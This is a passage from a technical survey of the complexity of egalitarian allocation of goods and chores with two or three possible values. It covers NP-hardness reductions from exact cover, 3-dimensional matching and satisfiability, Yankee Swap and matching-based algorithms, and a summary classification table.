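Suppose k triples form an exact cover. The agent for each of these triples takes its three element items, worth 3 in total. No two of these agents need the same item, because the triples do not overlap. The other t − k agents take one filler each, also worth 3. In the example, the agents for {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} take their element items, and the agent for {1, 4, 5} takes f.

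Conversely, suppose every agent's bundle is worth at least 3. There are only t − k fillers, so at least k agents get no filler. Such an agent gets value only from the three element items in its triple, each worth 1, so it must hold all three. Each item has only one holder, so these agents' triples do not overlap. Any k of these triples contain all 3k elements and so form an exact cover.

The no-instance has the same number of triples, so it also has one filler. If {1, 5, 6} takes the filler, {1, 2, 3} can take all its element items, and {3, 4, 5} is left with items 4 and 5, worth 2. The proof rules out an egalitarian welfare of 3, so the optimum is 2.

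The reduction needs exactly t − k fillers. With f fillers, the same counting argument shows that everyone can reach 3 exactly when some t − f of the triples are pairwise disjoint. An extra filler would make the no-instance solvable, since two agents could take fillers and the third could take its own element items. If there were one filler fewer, the yes-instance would be unsolvable, because three agents cannot each get three of six element items.

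The reduction runs in polynomial time and produces t agents and t + 2k items, with no number in the table above 3. Egalitarian allocation is therefore strongly NP-hard and has no FPTAS unless P = NP. The items are worth at most 3k + 3(t − k) = 3t in total, so the optimum is at most 3. It is exactly 3 if there is an exact cover and at most 2 if there is not, so no polynomial-time algorithm has an approximation factor below 3/2 unless P = NP. The problem remains hard when every element lies in exactly three triples. In that case t = 3k, so the instances have 3k agents and 5k items, and only three agents want each element item.

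The result for these values is also a special case of the theorem by Fitzsimmons and colleagues on three distinct non-negative values, which is proved by reductions from satisfiability and from covering the edges of a graph. The proof from X3C is much shorter because a triple of items worth 1 each has a total value of 3.

### Values 0, 1 and 2

Lowering the threshold T from 3 to 2 would raise the bound on approximation from 3/2 to 2. With T = 2, an agent needs only two items worth 1, but a triple has three elements. The reduction therefore starts from three-dimensional matching (3DM) and creates items only for the elements of Y and Z. The elements of X determine which agents can use which filler items.

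Let t_x be the number of triples that contain the element x of X. If t_x = 0 for some x, the answer is no, so assume that every t_x is at least 1. The items are

- one for each element of Y and Z, worth 1 to the agents whose triples contain it and 0 to the others,
- t_x − 1 fillers for each x, worth 2 to the t_x agents whose triples contain x and 0 to the others.

Of the triples P, Q and R above, two contain x1 and one contains x2, so there is one filler for x1, called d, and none for x2. The table also shows R′, which replaces R in the no-instance.

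| | y1 | y2 | z1 | z2 | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = (x1, y1, z1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Q = (x1, y2, z2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| R = (x2, y2, z2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R′ = (x2, y1, z2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that k triples together contain every element exactly once. For each x, the agent of the chosen triple containing x takes that triple's items from Y and Z, worth 1 + 1 = 2. The other t_x − 1 agents whose triples contain x take one filler each. In the example, P takes y1 and z1, R takes y2 and z2, and Q takes d.

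Conversely, suppose that every agent has utility at least 2. For each x, there are t_x agents but only t_x − 1 fillers that they value, so at least one of these agents holds no such filler. That agent must hold both the Y item and the Z item of its triple. Choosing one such agent for each x gives k triples with different elements of X. Their elements of Y and Z also differ because each item has only one holder, so the triples solve the 3DM instance.

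In the instance with R′, that agent can reach 2 only with y1 and z2. This leaves P with z1 and Q with y2, each worth 1, and only one of them can have d, so the other stays at 1. The optimum is therefore 1, reached for example when P takes d, Q takes y2 and R′ takes y1 and z2.

The items are worth at most 2k + 2(t − k) = 2t in total, so the optimum is at most 2. It is 2 if the 3DM instance has a solution and at most 1 if it does not, so no polynomial-time algorithm achieves an approximation factor below 2 unless P = NP.

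Bezáková and Dani proved this bound, also by a reduction from 3DM. Ferraioli and colleagues report that Golovin obtained it independently with a different reduction. Feige notes in *On Allocations that Maximize Fairness* that the bound holds even when all agents who value an item give it the same value. The construction above has this property, because every filler is worth 2 or 0 and every other item is worth 1 or 0.

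Maximising egalitarian welfare remains NP-hard even when each item has positive value for at most three agents. The construction produces such instances when no element lies in more than three triples, and 3DM remains NP-complete under that restriction. *Conflict and Fairness in Resource Allocation* (2024) uses a similar reduction for a problem in which certain items cannot go to the same agent. That reduction has at most three agents for each element of one group, fillers worth 2, and element items worth 1. Ferraioli and colleagues cite two further proofs of the factor-2 bound that need only two interested agents per item. Maximising egalitarian welfare is trivial if only one agent values each item.

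### The scheduling version of the argument

A closely related reduction appeared earlier in *Approximation Algorithms for Scheduling Unrelated Parallel Machines* (Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos, 1990), which studies how to assign jobs to machines so that the last machine finishes as early as possible. *Computing Socially-Efficient Cake Divisions* (Aumann, Dombb and Hassidim, 2012) traces ideas in Bezáková and Dani's proof back to that paper.

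In the scheduling reduction, each triple of a 3DM instance becomes a machine. Each element of Y and Z becomes a job that takes one unit of time on the machines whose triples contain it. Each x adds t_x − 1 dummy jobs, which take two units on the machines whose triples contain x. On any other machine, a job takes too long to finish by time 2.

The jobs need at least 2k + 2(t − k) = 2t units of time in total, so the t machines can finish by time 2 only if each works for exactly two units. For each x, the t_x − 1 dummy jobs then fill all but one of the machines for x. The remaining machine must run the two jobs from its triple. As before, this is possible exactly when the 3DM instance has a solution.

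If the exact cover instance has no solution, the optimal finishing time in scheduling is at least 3 instead of 2, and the optimal egalitarian welfare in allocation is at most 1 instead of 2. A difference of one unit is therefore a factor of 3/2 in scheduling but 2 in allocation.

Aumann and colleagues used 3DM to extend the factor-2 bound to dividing a continuous resource, such as the time in a conference hall, when each person must get one uninterrupted piece.

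The gap between T and T − 1 cannot give a bound better than 2. At T = 1, with whole-number values, each agent needs only one item of positive value, and a matching algorithm can check whether this is possible. The problem can therefore be hard only when T is at least 2. A stronger bound would need a reduction whose no-instances leave some agent with less than half of T in every allocation. In October 2026, Vu and colleagues still gave 2 as the best known bound for arbitrary additive values.

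### Values 3 and c

Both reductions so far rely on some items being worthless to some agents. An agent without a filler has only a few useful items left, so it must hold all of them. If every item has a positive value for everyone, an agent can always make up a shortfall with more items, but hardness can still arise because the values do not add up to the required total.

Take an instance of exact cover by 3-sets (X3C) with 3k elements and t triples, and let c be an integer greater than 3 that is not divisible by 3. Create one agent for each triple and one item for each element. An element's item is worth c to the agents whose triples contain that element and 3 to everyone else. Add c(t − k) filler items worth 3 to everyone, and ask whether every agent can receive items worth at least T = 3c.

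If an exact cover exists, each agent in it takes its three element items, worth 3c in total. The other t − k agents take c fillers each, also worth 3c in total.

The other direction begins with the total value. An element item is worth at most c to its holder and a filler exactly 3, so all agents together have at most

3k × c + c(t − k) × 3 = 3ct.

If each of the t agents has at least 3c, the total is at least 3ct, so it must be exactly 3ct. Each agent therefore has exactly 3c, because a surplus for one would mean a shortfall for another. Every element item also belongs to an agent whose triple contains it, because otherwise it would contribute 3 instead of c.

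Now take one agent with h element items and l fillers. Its value is

ch + 3l = 3c, so 3l = c(3 − h).

The left side is divisible by 3, so the right side must be too. Since 3 does not divide c, it must divide 3 − h. At most three element items are worth c to an agent, so h is 0 or 3. Every agent therefore holds either all three of its element items or none. The triples of the agents who hold all three do not overlap, and because every element item has a holder, these triples form an exact cover.

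For c = 4, the threshold is 12. The table shows how close an agent can get to 12 with each number of element items:

| Element items | Value from them | Largest total up to 12 | Smallest total from 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 (4 fillers) | 12 (4 fillers) |
| 1 | 4 | 10 (2 fillers) | 13 (3 fillers) |
| 2 | 8 | 11 (1 filler) | 14 (2 fillers) |
| 3 | 12 | 12 (no fillers) | 12 (no fillers) |

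The yes-instance has six element items and four fillers. Agents {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} take their element items, and {1, 4, 5} takes the four fillers, so everyone has 12. In the no-instance, {1, 2, 3} can take its three element items for 12, {1, 5, 6} can take items 5 and 6 and one filler for 11, and {3, 4, 5} can take item 4 and three fillers for 13. The total is still 36, but no allocation of whole items gives every agent 12, so the optimum is 11.

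The proof fails if c is divisible by 3. With c = 6 there are six fillers and the threshold is 18. In the no-instance, {1, 2, 3} can take its three element items, {1, 5, 6} can take items 5 and 6 and two fillers, and {3, 4, 5} can take item 4 and four fillers. Everyone then has 18 although there is no exact cover, because two fillers are worth as much as one element item. Dividing the values 3 and 6 by 3 gives 1 and 2, and the extension of Yankee Swap to the values 1 and c solves this case in polynomial time.

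The same construction works for any coprime values p < q with p ≥ 3. It starts from p-dimensional matching, where each set contains one element from each of p groups. The sets must have p elements because the equation qh + pl = pq forces h to be a multiple of p. If p = 5 and the sets were triples, no agent could reach the exact total using the three items for its triple's elements. Akrami, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Maximizing Nash Social Welfare in 2-Value Instances*, explain why p-dimensional matching is NP-hard for every p above 3. Copying the group Z of a 3DM instance p − 3 times, and adding to each triple the copies of its Z element, produces an equivalent instance with sets of p elements.

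Akrami and colleagues published this reduction for Nash welfare, but it also proves hardness for egalitarian welfare. If the matching instance has a solution, all agents can reach the same target value. If it has none, the product of the agents' values is always lower than it would be if everyone reached the target, so at least one agent must fall short. Vu and colleagues state the result for egalitarian welfare and show that the optimum is pq if there is a matching and at most pq − 1 otherwise. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm has an approximation factor below pq/(pq − 1). This bound is 12/11 for the values 3 and 4, but only 300/299 for 3 and 100.

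A single unsatisfied agent lowers Nash welfare much less than egalitarian welfare. In the no-instance with c = 4, the three agents have 12, 11 and 13, so the product is 1,716 instead of 1,728. The cube root, which gives an average per agent, is about 0.2 per cent lower, and the difference would shrink if the instance had many more agents with 12 each. To prove that Nash welfare is hard to approximate, Akrami and colleagues therefore needed a gap version of 4-dimensional matching, in which it is hard to tell whether a matching can include nearly all the elements or always leaves out about one in 54. For the values 4 and 5, they obtain a bound of 1.000015, whereas ordinary 4-dimensional matching gives 20/19, or about 1.05, for egalitarian welfare.

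The construction also extends to items with negative value. *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* (2023) uses a reduction from p-dimensional matching for the case where each item is worth either q or −p to an agent.

### Why triples and not pairs

Although the reduction is restricted to p ≥ 3, the same construction works for p = 2. It then starts from the problem of deciding whether k of t given pairs contain each of 2k elements exactly once. Each element item is worth c, for some odd c, to the agents whose pairs contain it and 2 to the others. There are also c(t − k) fillers worth 2 to everyone, and T = 2c. The proof is the same as before, with each agent taking both of its element items or neither.

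For example, take the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {2, 3} with c = 3. There are three fillers and T = 6. Agents {1, 2} and {3, 4} take their element items, worth 3 each, and agent {2, 3} takes the three fillers, worth 2 each, so each agent gets 6.

The construction is correct, but it doesn't prove hardness, because a reduction must start from a hard problem and covering elements with pairs is easy. If the elements are points and the pairs are edges, an exact cover is a perfect matching, a set of edges that meets every point exactly once. Jack Edmonds gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one in any graph in 1965.

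Pairs and triples differ when we try to improve a partial solution. With pairs, an augmenting path is enough, as in the search for one item per agent. If {2, 3} is the only pair chosen so far, the path adds {1, 2}, drops {2, 3} and adds {3, 4}. Dropping a pair to make room for another uncovers only one further element, so the changes always form a single path. Finding the path is harder in a general graph than in one with agents on one side and items on the other, because the search can run around an odd cycle, which Edmonds's algorithm handles.

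With triples, adding one set can require several separate repairs. Suppose that {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} belong to a partial solution and we want to add {1, 4, 7}. We must drop all three existing triples, which uncovers 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9. Covering each of these may require dropping other triples, each of which can uncover two more elements, and the separate repairs may need the same element. The search no longer follows a single path, and the number of combinations of repairs can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

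In the reduction with values 0, 1 and 2, an agent can reach the threshold with two element items, one from Y and one from Z, and the fillers account for the triple's element of X. Suppose that filler d were worth 2 to all three agents in the instance with P, Q and R′. P could then take y1 and z1, Q could take y2 and z2, and R′ could take d, so everyone would reach 2 although the 3DM instance has no solution. If every agent valued all t − k fillers at 2, reaching the threshold would only require k disjoint pairs from Y and Z, which is a matching problem. The problem becomes hard when each filler is useful only to the agents for one element of X, because the solution must then include one pair for each x.

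### What a failed reduction leaves open

A failed reduction does not prove a case easy. The universal fillers in the last example lead to instances with the values 0, 1 and 2 that matching solves, but the problem with these values is NP-hard in general, as the 3DM reduction proves. If the source problem is easy, it follows only that the instances built from it are easy. Other instances with the same values may encode a harder problem, and a reduction from satisfiability may succeed where one from exact cover does not. When valuations are not additive, a triple can also be encoded as a bundle that has value only when it is complete.

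The pair construction gave no hardness result when the two values are 2 and an odd number c, but proving this case easy requires an algorithm that solves every instance. In 2021, Akrami and colleagues listed the case as open for Nash welfare. By 2024, Fitzsimmons and colleagues could cite a polynomial-time algorithm for it. For egalitarian welfare, Vu and colleagues gave one in October 2026 that reduces the threshold question to finding a maximum-weight matching in a graph.

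## Goods with only two or three possible values

Suppose every entry in the table of values is one of a few fixed whole numbers. The numbers are the same for all agents, but agents may disagree about which items deserve which number. A questionnaire that lets people mark each item only as "fine" or "excellent" produces such a table. Dividing all entries by a common factor does not change which allocations are best, so the values 6 and 9 are the same case as 2 and 3. Once all common factors are divided out, the two-value problem is easy if the smaller value is 0, 1 or 2, and hard if it is 3 or more. With three different non-negative values, the problem is always hard.

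### Values 1 and c

The flow test solves the case of values 0 and 1. Suppose instead that the values are 1 and a whole number c > 1. An item is high for an agent who values it at c and low for an agent who values it at 1. Every agent now gets some value from every item, so an algorithm has to allocate the high items well and then use the low ones to even out the agents' totals.

Akrami and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm of this kind for Nash welfare. It first spreads the high items as evenly as possible among agents who value them at c, using paths as in the 0/1 case. It then gives out the other items one at a time, always to the agent with the smallest total. Finally, it moves items one at a time from the richest agent to the poorest, who may assign them only the low value, and keeps the best allocation it finds.

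When values are 0 and 1, maximising the product of the agents' values and maximising the smallest value lead to the same allocations, but with values 1 and c they may not. In an example from Cousins and colleagues, A values each of six items at 1 and B values each at 5. Giving each agent three items maximises the product, at 3 × 15 = 45, but leaves A with 3. Giving A five items and B one leaves both with 5, the egalitarian optimum, although the product falls to 25. A theorem about maximising the product therefore does not settle the egalitarian problem.

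Cousins and colleagues solve the egalitarian problem with a version of Yankee Swap that finds leximin allocations. All items start in the pool, and all agents start in play for high items. Each round goes as follows:

1. Choose the agent with the lowest value. In a tie, prefer agents still in play, and among those the one with the highest priority.
2. If the agent is in play, look for a transfer path on which everyone who takes an item values it at c. If there is one, carry it out, which raises the chosen agent's value by c and changes nobody else's. If there is none, the agent goes out of play for high items.
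3. If the agent was already out of play, it takes any unallocated item, which is worth 1 to it. This item still counts as part of the pool in later searches. If a path ends at it, its holder gets another unallocated item in exchange.

The algorithm stops when every item has been allocated. Suppose c = 2 and there are nine items. A values items 1 and 2 at 2, B values item 1 at 2, C values items 3, 4 and 5 at 2, and all other values are 1.

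| Step | A | B | C | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes 1 | 1 | | | 2, 0, 0 |
| B takes 1 from A, who takes 2 | 2 | 1 | | 2, 2, 0 |
| C takes 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2, 2, 2 |
| A and B find no path and go out of play, C takes 4 | 2 | 1 | 3, 4 | 2, 2, 4 |
| A and B take low items in turn | 2, 5, 7 | 1, 6, 8 | 3, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| C takes 5 from A, who gets 9 instead | 2, 7, 9 | 1, 6, 8 | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 4, 6 |

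The optimum is 4. For everyone to reach 5, the agents would need at least eleven items between them, and there are only nine.

As in the original Yankee Swap, there are at most m + n rounds, and the running time is of the same order.

The correctness proof uses an exchange argument. Suppose that agent i has at least two more high items than agent j, and that a path could move one high item from i to j. If j holds at least c low items, j can give c of them to i in return. Neither agent loses, and the high items are spread more evenly. If j holds fewer than c low items, then i would still be better off than j is now after giving up a high item, so the move helps the poorer agent and improves the allocation in the leximin order. Some optimal allocation therefore spreads its high items evenly.

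The exchange works because one high item is worth a whole number of low ones. Akrami and colleagues show how it can fail otherwise, using two identical agents and five items, two of them high. If low items are worth 2 and high items 3, spreading the high items evenly gives totals of 7 and 5, while giving both high items to one agent and the three low ones to the other gives each agent 6.

### Values 2 and an odd number

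Akrami and colleagues also solved the case where items are worth 2 or an odd number c for Nash welfare. After balancing the high items and handing out the low ones, their algorithm rearranges the least valuable bundles. On a scale where low items are worth 1, these bundles have values x, x + ½ and x + 1, and the algorithm makes as many of them as possible worth x + ½. Whether a bundle can be worth x + ½ depends on the parity of its number of high items. In a later proof, the same group does the rearrangement by solving n² matching problems with such parity conditions.

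This result does not cover egalitarian welfare. If A values each of six items at 2 and B values each at 5, giving each agent three items maximises the product of their values, at 6 × 15 = 90, but giving A four and B two raises the minimum from 6 to 8. In 2023, Cousins and colleagues left open whether leximin allocations could be found efficiently for some non-integer values of c when the low value is 1.

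Vu and colleagues settled the egalitarian question by counting items. Fix a threshold T, and suppose that an agent holds k high items. The number of items the agent needs in total is k plus the number of low items that make up the difference. For T = 12, the counts are:

| Values | No high items | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Items saved by each further high item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | | 3, 3, 3 |
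| 2 and 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | | 0, 0, 1 |

Everyone can reach T if and only if high items can be assigned to agents who value them highly so that these needs sum to at most m. The remaining items can then go to anyone who still needs some, because every item is worth at least the low value to everyone. Deciding whether everyone can reach T therefore reduces to finding an assignment that minimises this sum.

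With the values 1 and 4, each high item saves three items, regardless of what else its holder has. For other thresholds, the last high item may save fewer, but never more. The best assignment is then a maximum-weight matching between items and places in the agents' bundles, with each edge weighted by the number of items saved.

With the values 2 and 3, one high item saves nothing, but two together save one item. Vu and colleagues represent a pair of places for high items by two points joined by an edge of weight 1. Each point also has an edge of weight 1 to every item that the agent values at 3. An empty pair contributes 1 to the matching through the edge between its points, a pair with one item also contributes 1, and a pair with two items contributes 2. Subtracting 1 from each gives the correct savings of 0, 0 and 1. For a general odd value c = 2s + 1 in place of 3, the edges to the items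 have weight s, and the savings are 0, s − 1 and 2s − 1.

In the earlier example, agents {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {2, 3} value the items in their pairs at 3, everyone values the three fillers at 2, and T = 6. An agent needs three items, or two if both are high. Without any savings the agents would need nine items, but there are only seven. In the best matching, {1, 2} and {3, 4} each receive both of their items, for a weight of 2 each, and {2, 3} uses its inner edge, for a weight of 1. The total of 5 is 2 more than three empty pairs contribute, so the matching saves the two items needed and everyone can reach 6.

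Some places do not belong to a pair. For the values 2 and 5 and T = 17, an agent needs 9, 7, 6, 4 and 4 items as the number of high items rises from 0 to 4, so the successive savings are 2, 1, 2 and 0. The first and last places are single, and the middle two form a pair. Vu and colleagues prove that filling these places in a different order cannot improve the matching. Their graph has at most m + 2nm points, so standard algorithms for maximum-weight matching run in polynomial time. They leave leximin allocations for these values as an open problem.

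### Smaller value 3 or more

The method stops working in the last row of the table, where the values are 3 and 4. One or two high items do not reduce the number of items an agent needs, but three reduce it by one. Finding the best assignment therefore means giving separate sets of three high items to as many agents as possible, which is what makes exact cover hard. The reduction in the previous section proves hardness for all coprime p < q with p ≥ 3, and rules out approximation factors below pq/(pq − 1) unless P = NP.

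The hard cases can still be approximated well, because each lies between two easy ones. Vu and colleagues take the ratio r = q/p of the high value to the low value, round it down and up to the nearest multiples of ½, solve both rounded instances exactly, and keep the solution that does better under the true values. When the values are 3 and 4, r = 4/3 lies between 1 and 3/2. Rounding up overstates the value of a high item by a factor of 9/8, so the solution is within a factor of 9/8 = 1.125 of the optimum. The lower bound for this case is 12/11, or about 1.09. The guaranteed factor is largest, about 1.22, when r is close to √(3/2), and it approaches 1 as r grows.

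### Three values: the reduction from satisfiability

Fitzsimmons and colleagues prove that maximising egalitarian welfare is APX-hard for any three whole-number values 0 ≤ a < b < c. This includes 0, 1 and 2, although the problem is easy with any two of those values. It also includes 100, 101 and 102, where each agent values all the items almost equally.

Their reduction starts from satisfiability. A formula consists of clauses, each with three literals, and a literal is either a variable or its negation. The question is whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause contains at least one true literal. The problem remains NP-complete in the version used here, where each variable appears exactly twice as itself and twice negated. A formula with V variables therefore has 4V literals in total, and so 4V/3 clauses.

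Fitzsimmons and colleagues illustrate their construction with this formula, in which V = 3:

(x or not y or not z), (x or y or not z), (not x or not y or z), (not x or y or z).

Each variable x has five items: two copies of the literal x, two copies of "not x", and one clog item. Another 2V special items bring the total to 7V. The 4V agents value the items as follows, and every value not listed is a.

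| Agents | Number | Items worth b | Item worth c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive agent of x | V | both copies of x | clog item of x |
| Negative agent of x | V | both copies of "not x" | clog item of x |
| Clause agent | 4V/3 | both copies of each of its three literals, and its own special item | none |
| Dummy agent | 2V/3 | all literal items, and its own special item | none |

Suppose first that c ≥ 2b and that some setting of the variables satisfies the formula. If x is true, the positive agent takes the clog item, worth c, and the negative agent takes both copies of "not x", worth 2b. If x is false, the two agents swap roles. The copies of the true literals are left over. Each clause agent takes its special item and a copy of one of its true literals, which together are worth 2b. There are enough copies because each literal appears in at most two clauses. This leaves 2V − 4V/3 = 2V/3 literal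 items, and each dummy agent takes one along with its special item. Every agent therefore gets at least 2b.

In the example, setting all three variables to true satisfies every clause:

| Agents | Items | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Positive agents of x, y and z | their clog items | c |
| Negative agents of x, y and z | both copies of "not x", "not y" and "not z" respectively | 2b |
| Clauses 1 and 2 | a special item and a copy of x each | 2b |
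| Clauses 3 and 4 | a special item and a copy of z each | 2b |
| Two dummy agents | a special item and a copy of y each | 2b |

Conversely, suppose that some allocation gives everyone more than a + b. If neither agent of a variable x holds its clog item, the item's holder values it at only a. Swapping it for any item that the positive agent holds benefits the positive agent, which valued that item at b or less, and does not hurt the former holder. After such swaps, one of the two agents of each variable holds that variable's clog item.

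The other 3V agents share at most 6V items, none of which is worth more than b to them. One item is not enough for any of them, so each must hold exactly two. A pair worth a + b is not enough either, so both items must be worth b.

Let x be true if its positive agent holds the clog item, and false otherwise. If x is true, its negative agent must hold both copies of "not x", the only items it values at b. If x is false, its positive agent must likewise hold both copies of "x". The variable agents therefore hold all copies of all false literals. Each clause agent also has two items worth b. At most one of them is its special item, so the other is a copy of one of its literals, and that literal must be true. This truth assignment therefore satisfies every clause.

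The optimum is therefore at least 2b if the formula is satisfiable and at most a + b if it is not. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves an approximation factor below 2b/(a + b). This bound is 2 for the values 0, 1 and any c ≥ 2, the same as in the reduction from 3-dimensional matching. It is 4/3 for 1, 2 and 4, and 20/19 for 9, 10 and 20.

This proof relies only on the hardness of deciding whether a formula is satisfiable. As with two values, the proof for Nash welfare needs a gap version, in which it is hard to distinguish formulas where nearly all clauses can be satisfied at once from those where at most about 1,015 in 1,016 can. For Nash welfare with the values 0, 1 and 2, Fitzsimmons and colleagues obtain a bound of only 1.00004.

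### When c is less than 2b

If c < 2b, the agent with the clog item has less than 2b, so the threshold must be lower than 2b. The same items and agents work when a = 0. If the formula is satisfiable, some allocation gives every agent at least c. Otherwise, every allocation leaves some agent with at most b, because a second item worth 0 adds nothing. The lower bound on the approximation factor is therefore c/b, which is 3/2 for the values 0, 2 and 3.

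For a > 0, a threshold of c may be too low to force anything. With the values 2, 3 and 4, a clause agent could reach 4 with its special item and any item it values at 2, whatever the formula. Fitzsimmons and colleagues therefore add V padding items, worth a to everyone. In a satisfiable instance, the agents with clog items take one each and reach a + c, so everyone has at least

T = min(a + c, 2b).

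There are now 8V items for 4V agents. One item is worth at most c < T, so every agent can reach T only if each gets exactly two items. An agent without a clog item again needs two items worth b, because a + b < T. The rest of the argument is unchanged. In an unsatisfiable instance the optimum is at most T − 1, so the lower bound on the approximation factor is T/(T − 1). For the values 2, 3 and 4, T = 6 and the bound is 6/5.

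### What satisfiability adds to exact cover

The reduction from exact cover by 3-sets does not carry over to the values 0, 1 and 2, because the threshold can no longer force an agent to take a whole triple. In the satisfiability reduction, no agent needs more than two items, and a clause agent needs only one of its three literals. The clog items keep these choices consistent, because an agent who does not get a clog item must take every copy of one literal, leaving none for the clause agents.

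The reduction from 3-dimensional matching also uses bundles of two items, and the same counting extends it to any a < b < c with c ≥ 2b. Let the element items be worth b and the fillers c to the agents who had a use for them, and let every other value be a. The t agents share t + k items. At most t − k agents can hold a filler that they value at c, and every other agent needs at least two items to get more than a + b. There are just enough items if exactly k agents have no such filler and each of them holds the two element items of its triple. For egalitarian welfare, the choice between the two source problems is therefore partly a matter of convenience. The satisfiability construction, with small changes, also works for Nash welfare and for many cases with negative values.

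### Why transfer paths fail with three values

When items are worth 1 or c, any c items worth 1 make up for losing an item worth c, so an algorithm does not need to search for particular ones. With three values, the items worth b are useful only to some agents, and an agent may need several of them to replace one item worth c.

The example above shows how this makes a search branch. Suppose x, y and z are true in the current allocation, and the clog item of x moves to the negative agent. The positive agent now needs both copies of x, which clause agents 1 and 2 hold, so both clause agents need a replacement at once. Clause agent 2 can take a copy of y from a dummy agent, who takes one of the copies of "not x" that the negative agent has released. Clause agent 1 can use only "not y" or "not z". The negative agents of y and z hold these, and each needs both of its copies unless it gets its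 clog item. Moving that clog item leaves another positive agent needing two items, and the search branches again, as it does with triples.

Fitzsimmons and colleagues conclude that their theorem marks a fundamental limit of path augmentation, the technique behind most of the algorithms for two values.

### The classification for non-negative values

The table lists the cases after dividing out common factors, with the Nash welfare results in a separate column. The egalitarian algorithm for the values 2 and odd c and the factor of √(3/2) both date from October 2026, after the three-value theorem.

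| Values | Egalitarian welfare | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | polynomial, by network flow | polynomial |
| 1 and c | polynomial (Cousins and colleagues) | polynomial (Akrami and colleagues) |
| 2 and odd c | polynomial (Vu and colleagues) | polynomial (Akrami and colleagues) |
| coprime p < q, with p ≥ 3 | no factor below pq/(pq − 1) unless P = NP, but a factor of √(3/2) is achievable (Vu and colleagues) | APX-hard (Akrami and colleagues for p ≥ 4, Fitzsimmons and colleagues for p = 3) |
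| a < b < c | APX-hard (Fitzsimmons and colleagues) | APX-hard (Fitzsimmons and colleagues) |

The last row also applies when four or more non-negative values are permitted. An instance that uses only three of them is still valid, so the extra values cannot make the problem easier.

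## Items that are burdens

When the items are chores, the worst-off agent is the one with the largest total burden, and the aim is to make that burden as small as possible. A chore with value −3 is a burden of 3. Every item must be allocated, because otherwise the best allocation would assign no chores. This requirement makes no difference for goods.

When the items are chores, maximising egalitarian welfare means minimising the largest total cost to any agent. Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos studied this as a scheduling problem, with agents as machines and chores as jobs. For arbitrary costs, their algorithm rounds the solution of a linear program to find an allocation whose largest total cost is at most twice the optimum, whereas no constant-factor approximation algorithm is known for goods.

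### Chores with two costs

When every chore gives each agent a disutility of either a or b, with 0 < a < b, the problem is solvable in polynomial time if b = 2a and APX-hard otherwise. Fitzsimmons and colleagues credit this classification to Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos and to later work by Chakrabarty, Khanna and Li. The problem is therefore APX-hard for chores with disutilities 1 and 3, although it is solvable in polynomial time for goods with values 1 and 3.

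The hardness proof for costs 1 and 3 follows the usual pattern for exact cover, with 3k elements and one agent for each of the t triples. The chores are

- one for each element, which costs 1 to the agents whose triples contain it and 3 to the others,
- t − k fillers, which cost 3 to everyone.

The problem is to decide whether the chores can be allocated so that each agent's cost is at most 3. Given an exact cover, each agent whose triple is in the cover takes the three chores in that triple, and every other agent takes one filler chore.

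Conversely, suppose no agent's cost exceeds 3. An agent with a filler can take nothing else, so t − k agents hold one filler each and the other k agents hold all 3k element chores. None of these k agents can hold more than three chores, so each holds exactly three, at a cost of 1 each. Each of the k agents therefore holds the three elements of its triple, and these k triples form an exact cover.

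The earlier no-instance had the triples {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 5, 6}, so there is one filler. An optimal allocation gives chores 1, 2 and 3 to agent {1, 2, 3} at a cost of 3, chores 4 and 5 to {3, 4, 5} at a cost of 2, and chore 6 and the filler to {1, 5, 6} at a cost of 4, so the optimum is 4. In general, the optimum is at most 3 if there is a cover and at least 4 if there is none, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor below 4/3 unless P = NP.

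The proof extends to any coprime costs p < q with q ≥ 3. The sets now have q elements. An element chore costs p to the agents whose sets contain it and q to the others. There are p(t − k) fillers costing q, and the limit is pq. The chores cost at least pqt in total, so every agent's cost must be exactly pq, and every element chore must go to an agent whose set contains it. For an agent with h element chores and l fillers, ph + ql = pq, so q divides h, and h is 0 or q.

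With goods, the sets in this construction had p elements, where p is the smaller of the two numbers, because an element item is worth q and an agent needs p of them to reach pq. As a chore, an element item costs only p, so q of them fit within pq and the sets have q elements. Exact cover is hard for sets of three or more elements, so goods are hard from p = 3 and chores from q = 3. The only costs left are 1 and 2, where the sets are pairs and finding an exact cover is a matching problem.

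### Why costs 1 and 2 are easy

An algorithm for costs 1 and 2 can count chores the way Vu and colleagues count goods. For a total cost limit of 6, the table shows the most chores an agent can take, depending on how many of them have cost 1 for that agent. The first row gives the number of goods an agent needs to reach a value of 6, depending on how many of them it values at 3.

| Cheap chores, or goods worth 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
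|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods worth 1 and 3: items needed | 6 | 4 | 2 | | | | |
| Chores costing 1 and 2: most items possible | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Chores costing 1 and 3: most items possible | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Everyone can stay within the limit exactly when we can assign low-disutility chores so that the agents' capacities add up to at least m. The remaining chores can go to anyone with room, because no chore has a disutility above the higher value.

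When chores cost 1 or 2 and the limit on each agent's total cost is even, one cost-1 chore doesn't increase the number of chores an agent can take, but two increase it by one. Goods worth 2 and 3 follow the same pattern, so the same graph of paired points works, with cost-1 chores in place of goods worth 3. If the limit is odd, the first cost-1 chore already increases the number by one, so each agent also gets one unpaired point. All edges count equally, and Edmonds's algorithm finds the largest matching.

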